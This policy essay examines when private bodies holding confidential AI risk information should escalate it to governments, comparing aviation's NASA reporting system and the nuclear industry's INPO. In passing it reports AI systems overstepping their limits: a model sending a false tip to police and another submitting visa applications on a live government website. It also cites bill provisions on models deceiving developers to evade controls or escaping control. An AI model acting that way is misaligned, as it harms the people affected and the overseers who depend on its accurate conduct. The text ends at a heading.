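# When confidential holders of AI risk information must tell governments

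## What a custodian is and what an escalation rule contains

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, share some of what they learn about the dangers of those systems with private bodies that promise to keep it confidential. Industry associations pass warnings between rival companies, and outside evaluators see unpublished results when they test a model for its developer. Such a body may eventually learn something that a government would want to know, and its staff will need a rule about whether to pass it on.

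Suppose a company is testing a model it has not released. In a simulation, the model breaks into the control system of a regional power grid and shuts the grid down with no human help. The company belongs to an industry body whose members have agreed to warn one another of such abilities in confidence. It sends the warning because a competitor's model may be only months from the same ability. Nobody has attacked a real grid. The company says it is working on safeguards and has set no release date. The industry body's staff now know about the model's ability, which the government does not, and they have promised to keep it confidential.

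Part of the example has already happened. In spring 2026 Anthropic found the hacking potential of its model Mythos 5 hazardous enough to slow the release, as Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also runs a confidential exchange like the one in the example. It covers "capabilities of concern", including offensive hacking, and is described in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

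The industry body in the example is a custodian, meaning a body outside government that holds safety information others gave it in confidence. The company is a contributor, meaning a person or company that gives information to a custodian. An escalation rule sets out when a custodian must or may pass confidential information to a public authority. Without such a rule, the custodian's staff have to decide under pressure what to do about the grid model, and contributors cannot know beforehand what they will do.

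*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a similar arrangement, in which a trusted intermediary accepts sensitive information and forwards it only to recipients, and only under conditions, that the parties fixed in advance. In the paper's main example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint, and the intermediary lodges it with the authorities only after at least one other person has complained about the same harasser. Since nobody has to go first, people may disclose things through the intermediary that they would never have disclosed directly. An escrow can therefore increase the amount of information that reaches recipients, even though it delays it. The drawback is that a complaint with no match may never be forwarded.

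The parallel with AI holds only partly. A harassment victim wants the intermediary to forward the complaint, whereas an AI company would usually prefer that the custodian didn't. Ayres and Unkovic also mention a closer parallel, a Denver addiction clinic whose patients left self-incriminating letters in a safe, for the clinic to send if a random test showed cocaine use. The patients hoped the letters would never be sent but had accepted the terms. Ayres and Unkovic also describe a real escrow agent's work as "largely ministerial". Counting complaints takes no special judgment, but someone at an AI custodian must judge whether a model is dangerous enough to tell a government.

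### The parts of a rule

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries and sorts their design choices into seven dimensions. These include who reports to whom, how far a risk must have developed towards harm, whether the law requires the report, and who learns the reporter's name. The framework describes how a report enters a system. An escalation rule governs a later step, when the holder of a report passes it to a government, and it needs parts that the framework lacks, chiefly a decision-maker and a deadline.

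The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, contains nearly all eight parts of an escalation rule. The version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the very largest developers. These verifiers would see unredacted records, and developers could bind them to confidentiality, so they would be custodians for much of what they learned, though they would also send the government regular assessment reports. The table compares the eight parts with the emergency duty that the bill would give verifiers.

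| Part | What it settles | The verifier's emergency duty |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Which of the custodian's holdings the rule reaches | Whatever the verifier learns in its work under the bill |
| Trigger | The condition that brings the rule into force | A model lacks acceptable safeguards in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Duty or permission | Whether the custodian must pass the information on, or may | Must |
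| Who decides | Whose judgment brings the trigger into play | The verifier's |
| Deadline | How soon the information must arrive, and when the clock starts | As soon as practicable, and at most 72 hours after the verifier's determination |
| Recipient | Which authority hears | The Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Names | Whether the contributor's identity travels with the information | No provision for removing it |
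| Use | What the recipient may do with the information | The Secretary considers an emergency order against the model |

Deciding what information an escalation rule should cover is harder for an industry body than for a verifier with one client. Staff who hold reports from several companies may see a danger that none of those companies has seen. If the rule refers only to "information received", it is unclear whether it covers what staff infer from the reports.

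The bill's trigger requires a catastrophic risk that is also imminent. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or an escape from its developer's control. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending". The grid model could plainly do harm on that scale, but it is still in a laboratory. The definition doesn't settle whether the risk is impending at that stage. The company could argue that it isn't until the company releases the model or a thief takes it, and a verifier might reply that a theft would come without warning.

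A duty to report obliges the custodian to pass the information on once the trigger is met. A permission to report lets it do so without breaking its promise, but leaves it free to stay silent. The House bill uses both, so a verifier *may* refer any violation of the verification rules to the Attorney General and *must* refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Either way, someone has to judge the facts, and in an industry body it matters a good deal who that is. If a board of member companies made the decision about the grid model, the contributor would vote on whether to report itself, and its competitors would vote on whether to report a rival.

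A deadline in hours means little unless the rule also specifies what starts the clock. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay of roughly two months. A 72-hour deadline counted from the tip would have passed long before Anthropic detected the problem, while one counted from detection would not have started running until late September. Under the House bill, the verifier's clock starts even later, when the verifier makes a formal determination, so a verifier that deliberated for a month over the grid model and then reported within three days would have met the deadline.

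The last three parts determine how much the contributor stands to lose. An authority with the power to halt a model can act on what it hears, but that power may also make contributors fear it more than an agency that only collects information. De-identification means removing whatever would show who made a report or whom it concerns. It works well where many people report similar events, as when NASA strips the names from pilots' safety reports. It would do little for the grid model, because the Forum has six members and an informed official could probably work out whose model it was from any description detailed enough to be useful.

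Finally, use restrictions limit what an authority may do with the information. They might, for instance, forbid it to use the information to punish the contributor. The House bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits and exempts their assessment reports from public-records requests, but its verification rules do not stop the government from using a referral against the developer.

### What a disclosure costs

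The staff in the example know about the grid model only because the company trusted them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear penalties from regulators, an advantage for competitors or legal liability. Hoefer explains the fear of liability. A candid account covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

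Most of the reports a custodian could lose describe events that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Compulsory reporting usually covers the severe cases. Safety researchers learn about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, largely because people choose to report them. An escalation rule written for rare emergencies could therefore lead contributors to withhold a much larger number of ordinary reports, if they do not trust that the rule will be applied only to those emergencies.

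But if the custodian stays silent and a thief copies the grid model, or the company releases it too early, people may die in a blackout that grid operators could have prepared for. No number of later reports would make up for those deaths. Telling the government is worth it when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the value of the reports it is likely to drive away. The harm prevented depends on whether the danger is real, whether the government already knows, and whether officials can do anything useful in time. A custodian can investigate those questions, but it will find it much harder to estimate how many future reports it would lose by telling the government.

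Contributors respond to the rule itself as well as to disclosures made under it. A broad rule can reduce reporting before anyone has used it, while a narrow one might encourage reporting because a company can see exactly which facts will be passed on and which will not. The escrow relies on the same logic, though the harassment escrow was an untried proposal when Ayres and Unkovic described it, and its depositors wanted their information to get out.

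Reporting systems can serve to learn from events or to hold someone responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare in practice, because the aims tend to call for opposite designs. This is a more general reason to expect trouble from escalation rules, which create a route to the authorities from a body that people joined in order to learn.

### Sharing information and reporting incidents

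In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It takes place before anything in particular has gone wrong and supports prevention and collective learning. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice from industry to a public authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. The law usually requires these reports, which give officials the knowledge they need for oversight.

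The Forum concludes that designers should not let participation in a sharing scheme trigger reporting obligations, because if it does, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". The Forum would leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. Its prediction is plausible, although its members are among the companies that would have to report, and it offers no measurements of how much companies would hold back.

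With the grid model, nothing has happened that would count as an incident, so the reporting channel does not apply. The developer has warned its competitors through the sharing channel. The Forum notes that a developer may brief a government voluntarily on a new capability, but if this developer chooses not to, neither channel brings the information to a government. An escalation rule would connect the two channels by turning something a company shared into something close to a report. The Forum warns against this kind of connection, so anyone who proposes an escalation rule has to show that it can be narrow enough not to interfere with ordinary sharing.

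The two are less distinct in practice than in the Forum's definitions. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer describes the channels these practices create for reporting incidents and near misses to the agencies. Such a report follows an event and goes to the government, but no law requires it.

### The developer's duty and the custodian's duty

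Most legal proposals put the duty to report on the developer, and the House bill does too, separately from the verifier's duty. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any of four kinds of event: theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or unauthorized access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that the event has occurred. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

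None of this would cover a successful attack on a simulated grid. The bill would also have large developers send the government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the government might learn of the attack from a summary some weeks late. The verifier's duty depends on risk and doesn't require an event, so it could apply on the day the verifier reached its conclusion. Another House bill, introduced in June 2026, would close the gap by making developers report dangerous capabilities themselves, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

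A custodian that learns of an incident in confidence has little left to escalate once the developer reports it to the government. Hoefer recounts that in 2026 an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, and that the company told the government itself. Cases are difficult when the contributor stays silent, either because no law covers the danger or because the company reads the law narrowly.

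The two duties also create different incentives. A company that must report on itself has a reason to investigate less and write less down; Wei and Heim note that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. A company whose custodian must report has a reason to tell the custodian less, but how much it can withhold depends on the custodian's powers. Under the House bill, a developer that refused its verifier access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. An industry forum has no such power, so the same reporting rule could reduce what companies tell it by far more.

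## How aviation reporting excludes crimes and accidents

American aviation has had a working escalation rule for half a century. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their own mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whose staff remove the names and publish the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses, pays for the system, but NASA runs it.

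NASA is a government agency, so a pilot who reports to ASRS has already told one part of the government. ASRS is therefore a model for a custodian's rules, not an example of a private custodian. But NASA has no power to punish anyone in aviation, and it stands between reporters and the FAA much as an industry body would stand between AI developers and a regulator. NASA also bars the system's analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time, a rule that a forum of AI developers would find hard to copy. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, by Reynard, the system's director in the 1990s, describes how a private contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, came to do most of the processing, but Battelle worked for NASA and under NASA's promise.

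The idea for the aviation reporting system came from a crash. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport descended too early and hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and noticed only after landing. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper marking the system's first 25 years, recounts that the United pilots told their company and that United warned all its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning TWA's.

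### What NASA does with a report

The current rules are in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an FAA guidance document (Advisory Circular 00-46F). Anyone may report, online or on a postage-free form. The sender's identifying details go in one section of the form, called the identity strip, and the account of what happened goes in the rest.

NASA staff first screen the report for any sign of a crime or an accident. They promptly refer information about a criminal offense to the Justice Department and the FAA. They send information about an accident to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates crashes. They also screen for time-critical hazards, which they refer to the FAA and other interested parties.

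NASA leaves names in the reports of crimes and accidents that it refers, but it de-identifies urgent hazard warnings before sending them out. Prosecutors need to identify suspects and crash investigators need to find witnesses, whereas an airport can repair a runway without knowing which pilot skidded on it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) mentions one such warning from ASRS, which led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet.

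If a report describes neither a crime nor an accident, an analyst studies it and may telephone the sender with questions. The analyst then deletes the names of people, companies and aircraft, and NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and mails it back to the sender. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so the FAA cannot later learn from NASA's files who wrote the report.

In Reynard's time, the first reader of a report was an attorney with a background in aviation law and safety. Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code, defined crimes, and an NTSB regulation defined accidents, so the attorney did not have to decide what should count as either. According to Eisenbraun's summary, accidents include events with fatal or serious injuries or substantial damage. When NASA had to forward a report, its staff told the sender, partly to explain why the promise of confidentiality no longer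 applied.

### Protection from punishment

Reynard distinguishes two protections for reporters because they serve different purposes. The first restricts how the FAA can use reports. Under FAA regulation 14 C.F.R. § 91.25, the agency will not use ASRS reports, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except information about accidents or crimes. The phrase about derived information prevents the FAA from using a report as a lead and building a case on what it then finds.

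The regulation does not stop the FAA from acting on what it learns elsewhere, for instance from a controller who saw the same event on radar. A second protection, the waiver of penalties, covers part of that gap. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
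2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
4. The person proves that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

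The stamped strip is the proof. NASA has kept no copy, so the reporter alone decides whether to reveal that a report exists. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but called the restriction on use "essential".

### Three reports in the same mailbag

Suppose an airline pilot reports to NASA that she misheard an instruction, descended a thousand feet too far and passed close to a private plane. Nobody was hurt and neither aircraft was damaged, so the report stays confidential. An analyst calls her and learns that two nearby navigation points have similar-sounding names. He thinks they could soon confuse another crew, so NASA warns the FAA about the names without identifying her. If the other pilot complains and the FAA opens a case, she can avoid a penalty by showing the strip proving she filed a report, provided she filed it in time and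 has a clean record.

The second report comes from a mechanic at a small airfield. He describes a light aircraft that took off at night without lights and nearly hit a fuel truck, and he adds that he had seen men loading cocaine into it. Most of his report concerns safety, and he may have done nothing wrong. The report still goes to the Justice Department and the FAA with his name and the names of everyone he mentions, because the rule covers any report that contains information about a crime, even if the reporter only witnessed it.

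In the third report, a private pilot describes landing too fast on a short runway and running into a ditch, where his passenger broke a leg. A broken leg is a serious injury, which makes the event an accident, so NASA sends the report to the NTSB and the FAA with his name. If the plane had stopped just short of the ditch, the same misjudgment would have been a near miss and NASA would have kept his name confidential. This rule spares NASA from judging how badly he flew, because the screener only needs to know what happened to the passenger and the plane, though it looks unfair to the pilot.

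### From five exclusions to two

The FAA ran the first version of the aviation reporting program itself. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency promised to waive discipline against everyone involved in an incident if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver excluded reckless operations, criminal offenses, gross negligence, willful misconduct and accidents. The FAA would protect a reporter's anonymity on written request, as far as the law allowed.

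The FAA received all the reports anyway, so these exclusions affected only what it could punish. This was a bad deal for pilots, because the FAA already had the pilot's written confession and also decided whether, for example, an approach in bad weather was careless or reckless, which is a matter of opinion.

The pilots' and controllers' organizations already distrusted the FAA. According to Eisenbraun, people who had supplied information for an earlier study of near midair collisions came to believe that the agency had manipulated some of it and left some out. Most aviation organizations opposed the new program. The FAA then turned to NASA, where researchers were already studying human error in flight, and NASA began receiving the reports on April 15, 1976.

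The new arrangement, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), "wholly excluded" only crimes and accidents. The FAA could no longer use a report of recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct to discipline anyone, but it could still punish such conduct using evidence it obtained independently. The FAA's examples of such conduct included buzzing people at dangerously low height and knowingly taking off in a badly overloaded plane. A pilot could confess either act to NASA, which would not pass on the pilot's name.

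The vaguer categories had moved from the list of things that removed all of a reporter's protection to the rules on what the FAA could punish using its own evidence. NASA no longer had to decide what counts as reckless, and by Eisenbraun's account it does not screen reports for violations of aviation regulations at all. For anyone writing rules for a custodian, the most useful lesson in this history seems to be that standards requiring judgment do less damage to trust when the authority applies them to its own evidence than when the custodian applies them to confidential reports.

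In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that during 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had been unable to take 116 others because of the waiver. He also said that at least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms with instructions to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that more than a quarter of the 116 cases were the agency's fault. The FAA then had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident, and in those cases it had missed the deadline.

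Bond's plan would have kept reports anonymous, but the head of the airline pilots' union said that nobody would give detailed information and then "have the FAA build a case against him". Eisenbraun rightly treats this as a misunderstanding, but it would still keep pilots from reporting.

The two sides settled within months. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) narrowed the waiver to inadvertent violations by people who could prove they had filed a report. The settlement also made the ban on using reports for enforcement a federal regulation. Until then, the ban had been a promise in a circular and an interagency agreement. The 1979 version denied the waiver to anyone with a violation on record since the program began, but by the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1985), the agency looked back only five years. Throughout, NASA has had to pass on reports with names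 attached only when they involve crimes or accidents.

NASA has a very good record of keeping its promise of confidentiality. The FAA counted no breaches in more than 17,000 reports by 1979 and none in more than 42,000 by 1985, and its current circular still records none under NASA's management. By about 2002 NASA had received more than 558,000 reports. The FAA is not a neutral source, but a pilot it had punished because of a leak would have had good reason to complain and a union to help.

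Referring a report of a crime or accident does not breach the promise of confidentiality, which never covered such reports. Referrals were rare in the first three months, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). Of the 1,464 reports that arrived, the staff forwarded 12, under 1%, as accidents and sent one more to NASA's lawyers as a possible crime. The lawyers decided that it was not a crime, and the staff removed the names and processed it like any other report. About 99% of the reporters had identified themselves fully enough for a follow-up call.

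### An airline's own program

Airlines also run their own confidential programs with the FAA's approval. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), or ASAP, employees report to a committee of a company manager, an employee representative, usually from the union, and an FAA inspector. The committee can investigate, interview people and prescribe retraining instead of punishment.

ASAP has five main exclusions, which people in the industry call the Big Five: criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. Accidents are not among them. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* adds that a report must not involve reckless conduct or an intentional violation, so ASAP screens for some categories that NASA has never had to screen for.

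Under the FAA's *Guidelines for Excluding ASAP Reports*, a report is excluded if it merely appears to involve possible Big Five activity. If a later investigation clears the employee, the FAA returns the report and the committee accepts it, provided it meets the other criteria. ASRS has no comparable process for readmitting a report that has gone to the Justice Department with a name on it.

An exclusion also means something different in the two systems. The FAA's inspector belongs to the ASAP committee and can see the reports, so the regulator learns little from an exclusion that it could not already find out. The employee, however, loses protection from punishment. In *AC 120-66A* (2000), an earlier version of the program's rules, the FAA reserved the right to use reports in the five categories for enforcement. If the committee cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation,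 the FAA's representative decides alone whether to accept it.

This helps explain why ASAP can use vaguer exclusions. Its committee, which includes someone from the pilot's side, can interview the pilot and debate whether a shortcut was reckless. NASA's analysts work alone and may not contact other people to check a reporter's story. An AI custodian that only receives reports would be in NASA's position, so it would need triggers it can apply to a report as written.

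One ASAP rule concerns harm that has not yet happened. If the committee learns of a question about a pilot's medical fitness to fly, it must immediately tell the FAA's regional flight surgeon. The committee only has to recognize the question, which a doctor then assesses. It does not have to conclude that the pilot is unfit.

NASA warns that an airline that runs a reporting program may be tempted to suppress safety information that embarrasses it or helps a competitor. If the airline doesn't share what it collects, other carriers can't learn from it, as happened before the TWA crash. This weakness matters for AI companies too.

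### Why these triggers work, and whether AI hazards share their features

A clerk could apply the ASRS triggers to most reports by checking facts, such as whether a passenger broke a leg, against a definition that NASA did not write. Some reports need a lawyer, as the one doubtful case in the first three months did, but nobody has to estimate how likely a future disaster is.

Reporters also know before they write what would trigger a referral. NASA's 1976 form already included instructions to report accidents to the NTSB instead, as federal rules required. A pilot who follows the instructions never gives NASA an account that it would have to forward, so the exclusion mainly directs reports elsewhere and only occasionally leads to a disclosure. The low number of referrals is partly a result of this, so it is weak evidence that people would keep reporting to a custodian that often passed their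 names on. Later evidence about punishment and reporting bears more directly on that question.

Finally, the authorities would learn of most of these events anyway. A crash leaves wreckage and injured people, and the operator has a separate legal duty to report it. This is less true of crimes, since a smuggling flight may never be discovered. Reynard justified forwarding reports of crimes on legal grounds, saying that NASA's staff could not put themselves above the law by withholding them. Forwarding them probably deters few reports, because smugglers have little reason to write to NASA, though an honest witness like the mechanic might hesitate to report.

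The AI model in the earlier example shut down a simulated power grid in its developer's laboratory. It has hurt nobody, so a trigger that depends on injury or damage would not apply. A trigger such as "imminent catastrophic risk" would require someone to judge the danger, which makes it closer to "reckless operation" than to "accident". A trigger based on a specific test result would be easier to apply. The judgment would then fall to whoever chose the test and decided what a model's success on it meant for real grids.

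An AI custodian could publish its trigger for disclosure in advance, as NASA does, but that would also tell contributors what to leave out. When a pilot leaves an accident out of a report to NASA, the NTSB still hears of it. If the developer left the grid result out of its reports to the custodian, and no law required it to tell a government directly, officials might hear nothing until the model was on sale or had been stolen. The custodian's disclosure would be more valuable than most of NASA's referrals, and would also damage trust more, because it would reveal a secret that the developer could otherwise have kept.

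So the long success of the two ASRS exclusions does not show that a custodian could add a third, for dangerous capabilities, with little downside. The closer parallel is how ASRS handles time-critical hazards, which, like dangerous capabilities, have not yet caused an accident and take expert judgment to recognize. In the program's first three months, NASA sent out 130 hazard bulletins and 12 accident referrals. By mid-August 1976 the FAA and others had answered 108 of the bulletins. Billings and colleagues counted 70 where the recipients had acted, were acting or planned to, although in 19 of these the work had begun before the bulletin arrived. Another 27 contained too little information or wrong information, or described something that study showed was not a problem.

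A quarter is a high rate of false or unusable alarms, but it was tolerable because a bulletin accused nobody and a mistaken one took up a few hours of an official's time. If each bulletin had given a pilot's name to the agency that licenses pilots, NASA would have needed much better evidence before sending it. De-identification therefore lets a custodian issue warnings earlier and on weaker evidence.

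A custodian could pass on some AI warnings this way, without naming the developer. It might tell grid operators that an unreleased model can break into a particular kind of control system, and the operators could start fixing the weakness without needing to know whose model it was, though they might guess. But officials need to know which company to contact if they want the developer itself to act, for instance by improving security around the model's weights or delaying its release.

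## What the nuclear industry's own inspectors tell the regulator

The American nuclear power industry has a private custodian of risk information whose reports identify the company. Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A presidential commission had concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

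At the time of the audit, INPO's teams visited each plant about every 17 months and wrote the utility a confidential report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and stations its own inspectors at them, can fine a utility or close a plant. INPO can do neither and relies instead on pressure from other utilities. INPO is a closer parallel than NASA to a forum of AI developers because its members pay for it and it depends on their cooperation.

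INPO also holds plants to higher standards than the law does, so a plant may get a harsh report without having broken any rule. If every criticism went to the NRC as a warning, utilities would suffer for having agreed to a stricter test. An escalation rule for INPO therefore has to separate the few findings that a regulator needs from the many that only show room for improvement.

### What INPO agreed to pass on

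The NRC and INPO have had written agreements since at least June 1981, when Dircks told the NRC's commissioners in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship* (1981) that all parties had signed one on operating data. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) is a much fuller version. Andersen explained in *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (2010) that the two sides updated it that year only because INPO had renamed one of its products.

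Neither side can enforce the agreement. Its use of words such as "shall" and "will" does not create a contract, and the NRC may depart from its terms whenever it thinks its responsibilities require that. INPO would face no penalty under the agreement for failing to report, even though its commitments are worded like a duty to do so.

Each side also has to use only its "best efforts" to inform the other, because it may not know how much the other already knows. INPO could therefore in good faith keep quiet about a fault, assuming the plant had already told the NRC.

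The clause closest to an escalation rule concerns information that INPO receives in confidence. The agreement excludes such "privileged" information, along with fragments of unfinished work, until someone has verified it and it is necessary or important to findings that support significant safety conclusions. Whoever holds it will then take "appropriate and timely steps" to lift the restriction.

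Suppose a technician tells an INPO team in confidence that his crew has been signing off tests of a backup pump without running them. At first this is only an allegation, and INPO can keep it confidential. The team then compares the test records with the pump's running-time meter, finds that the technician was right, and recommends an overhaul of the plant's testing program. INPO should now lift its restriction on the information. But INPO decides for itself when an allegation counts as verified and how much it matters, and it has no deadline. Lifting the restriction also does not require notifying the NRC directly, and INPO could arguably comply by putting the fact in a report that an NRC inspector might read weeks later.

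Requiring verification protects plants from rumors but slows warnings. NASA issues hazard bulletins on much weaker evidence. INPO's rule would work badly in the case of the model that shut down a simulated power grid. An AI industry forum's staff would probably have no access to the model and so could not repeat the test, and the report would stay confidential however alarming it was.

INPO follows a more routine procedure for events at plants. It screens them and, in periodic conference calls, tells the NRC which events and safety issues it considers significant and what warnings it is preparing for the industry. It also gives the NRC the finished warnings, which the agency treats as confidential commercial information.

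Plant evaluations are more sensitive. Under the 2007 text, INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors read the evaluation reports at the plant, and NRC managers may read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC may send someone to watch an evaluation if the utility agrees, though normally not an official from the region that oversees the plant.

The NRC limits how it uses the INPO reports it reads. Because INPO has its own system for getting members to fix problems, the agency will pursue "only significant safety problems" that it has no other reasonable way to address. If a utility discovers a violation through an INPO visit, the NRC applies its policy for violations that plants find themselves, which is generally more lenient. The NRC's restriction has an exception for serious danger, whereas the FAA's ban on using pilots' reports has exceptions only for accidents and crimes. The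 NRC therefore kept more freedom to act than the FAA did, and INPO's members accepted a less certain promise than pilots received.

### From the 1988 text to the present one

An earlier agreement, dated October 20, 1988, is attached to a letter from Senator Alfonse D'Amato of New York (D'Amato, 1990). Its clause on privileged information is nearly identical to the one in the 2007 text, though other terms changed.

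| Term | 1988 | 2007, as updated in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort each side owes | Best efforts and "a reasonable degree of care" to pass on significant safety information in time | Best efforts |
| Significant events | INPO sends timely lists of events | INPO reports events and other safety issues in conference calls |
| Evaluation findings the NRC pursues | "Primarily" potentially significant safety problems that it cannot reasonably address otherwise | Only significant safety problems that it cannot reasonably address otherwise |
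| The NRC's own warnings to the industry | The NRC tries to check whether INPO's warning makes its own unnecessary | INPO's warning may be a factor but cannot be the only reason for the NRC to issue none |

Removing "reasonable degree of care" weakened the only wording about speed that applied to significant safety information in general. The change in the third row also favored the utilities, because a problem now had to be significant, not just potentially significant. But neither text was binding, and both left the NRC free to do what it judged necessary, so the redrafting may have changed little in practice.

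The change in the last row went the other way, and it followed a criticism by GAO. In June 1989, poor drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew then put a cable in the wrong place, two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the utility shut the reactor down. INPO sent the industry a report in September. In December, NRC staff decided that other plants needed a warning, but they dropped their plan to issue one when they learned that INPO already had.

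GAO counted about 12 such cases over two years, when the NRC was issuing some 90 notices a year. Utilities had the warnings they needed, and INPO had acted faster than the NRC at Brunswick. But the NRC publishes its notices and INPO does not, so the public never learned that the NRC thought these faults might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. The 2007 text only partly follows that recommendation.

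The current agreement dates from December 1, 2022 (NRC file number ML23026A093), and the NRC (2026) scheduled its annual August meeting with INPO under it. Its training provisions seem close to the earlier ones, judging by Miller (2023), the NRC's summary of an earlier annual meeting. The NRC examines new reactor operators, audits or monitors the tests that experienced operators must retake, tracks errors by plant staff and inspects training when it has cause. The 2007 text also allowed the NRC to conduct the repeat tests itself, an option that Miller does not list.

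The NRC depends directly on INPO's judgment about training. It accepts accreditation by INPO's training academy as a way of meeting its own rules, and every operating power reactor has this accreditation. Yet under the 2007 text, the NRC would ask the utility to report any change in a plant's accreditation status, and INPO did not have to report it.

### The plant operator's own duty to report

INPO can keep so much confidential because the law makes plants report on themselves. Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations requires operators to phone the agency about emergencies and other listed events. Under the version that took effect in 2001, they had an hour to report a declared emergency and four or eight hours to report less urgent events, such as a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its license. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event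 Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* describes the worksheets the NRC publishes to show callers the order in which it will ask for information. Section 50.73 requires written reports as well, covering shutdowns and departures from the technical specifications.

Part 21 of the same regulations covers dangers that have not yet caused an event. A director or responsible officer of a company that runs a plant, or supplies its basic components, must notify the NRC if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. They are exempt only if they actually know that the NRC has been adequately informed. INPO's best-efforts clause leaves more room to assume that the NRC already knows.

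Because of these duties, INPO's findings can reach the government even if INPO tells nobody outside the company. When its team tells the plant's managers that the pump tests were fake, the managers can no longer say they did not know. If the skipped tests broke the technical specifications, the utility must report them.

GAO's findings are consistent with this. NRC staff could not name a case in which reading an INPO evaluation had led them to pursue a safety problem. They said their inspectors usually knew of the problems already, and utilities would normally have to report the significant ones anyway. The staff were describing their own agency's performance, so their account is not independent proof that the NRC missed nothing. But GAO also searched the NRC's files and found no sign that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

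The NRC had relied more on INPO's evaluations in the past. It used to send teams of experienced inspectors to judge how well utilities managed their plants. It raised the number of these inspections to 10 in 1981, then cut it to between three and six a year because INPO had begun doing similar work. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive. The cut probably avoided duplicated effort, but it also meant that some of what the NRC would once have learned firsthand was now in INPO's confidential reports.

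An AI forum could rely much less on its members' legal duties. It could tell the developer of the grid model that the result was dangerous, but the developer already knows that and has no incident to report. A closer equivalent of Part 21 would require a company's officers to report a dangerous ability when they learned of it, before anyone had used it.

What nuclear operators must report could also change. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the NRC's chairman about a revision of 47 regulations and changes the agency had already made to its oversight of reactors. If the revision narrowed what operators must report, the NRC would learn less when INPO stayed silent, even if INPO's agreement stayed the same.

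### Peach Bottom

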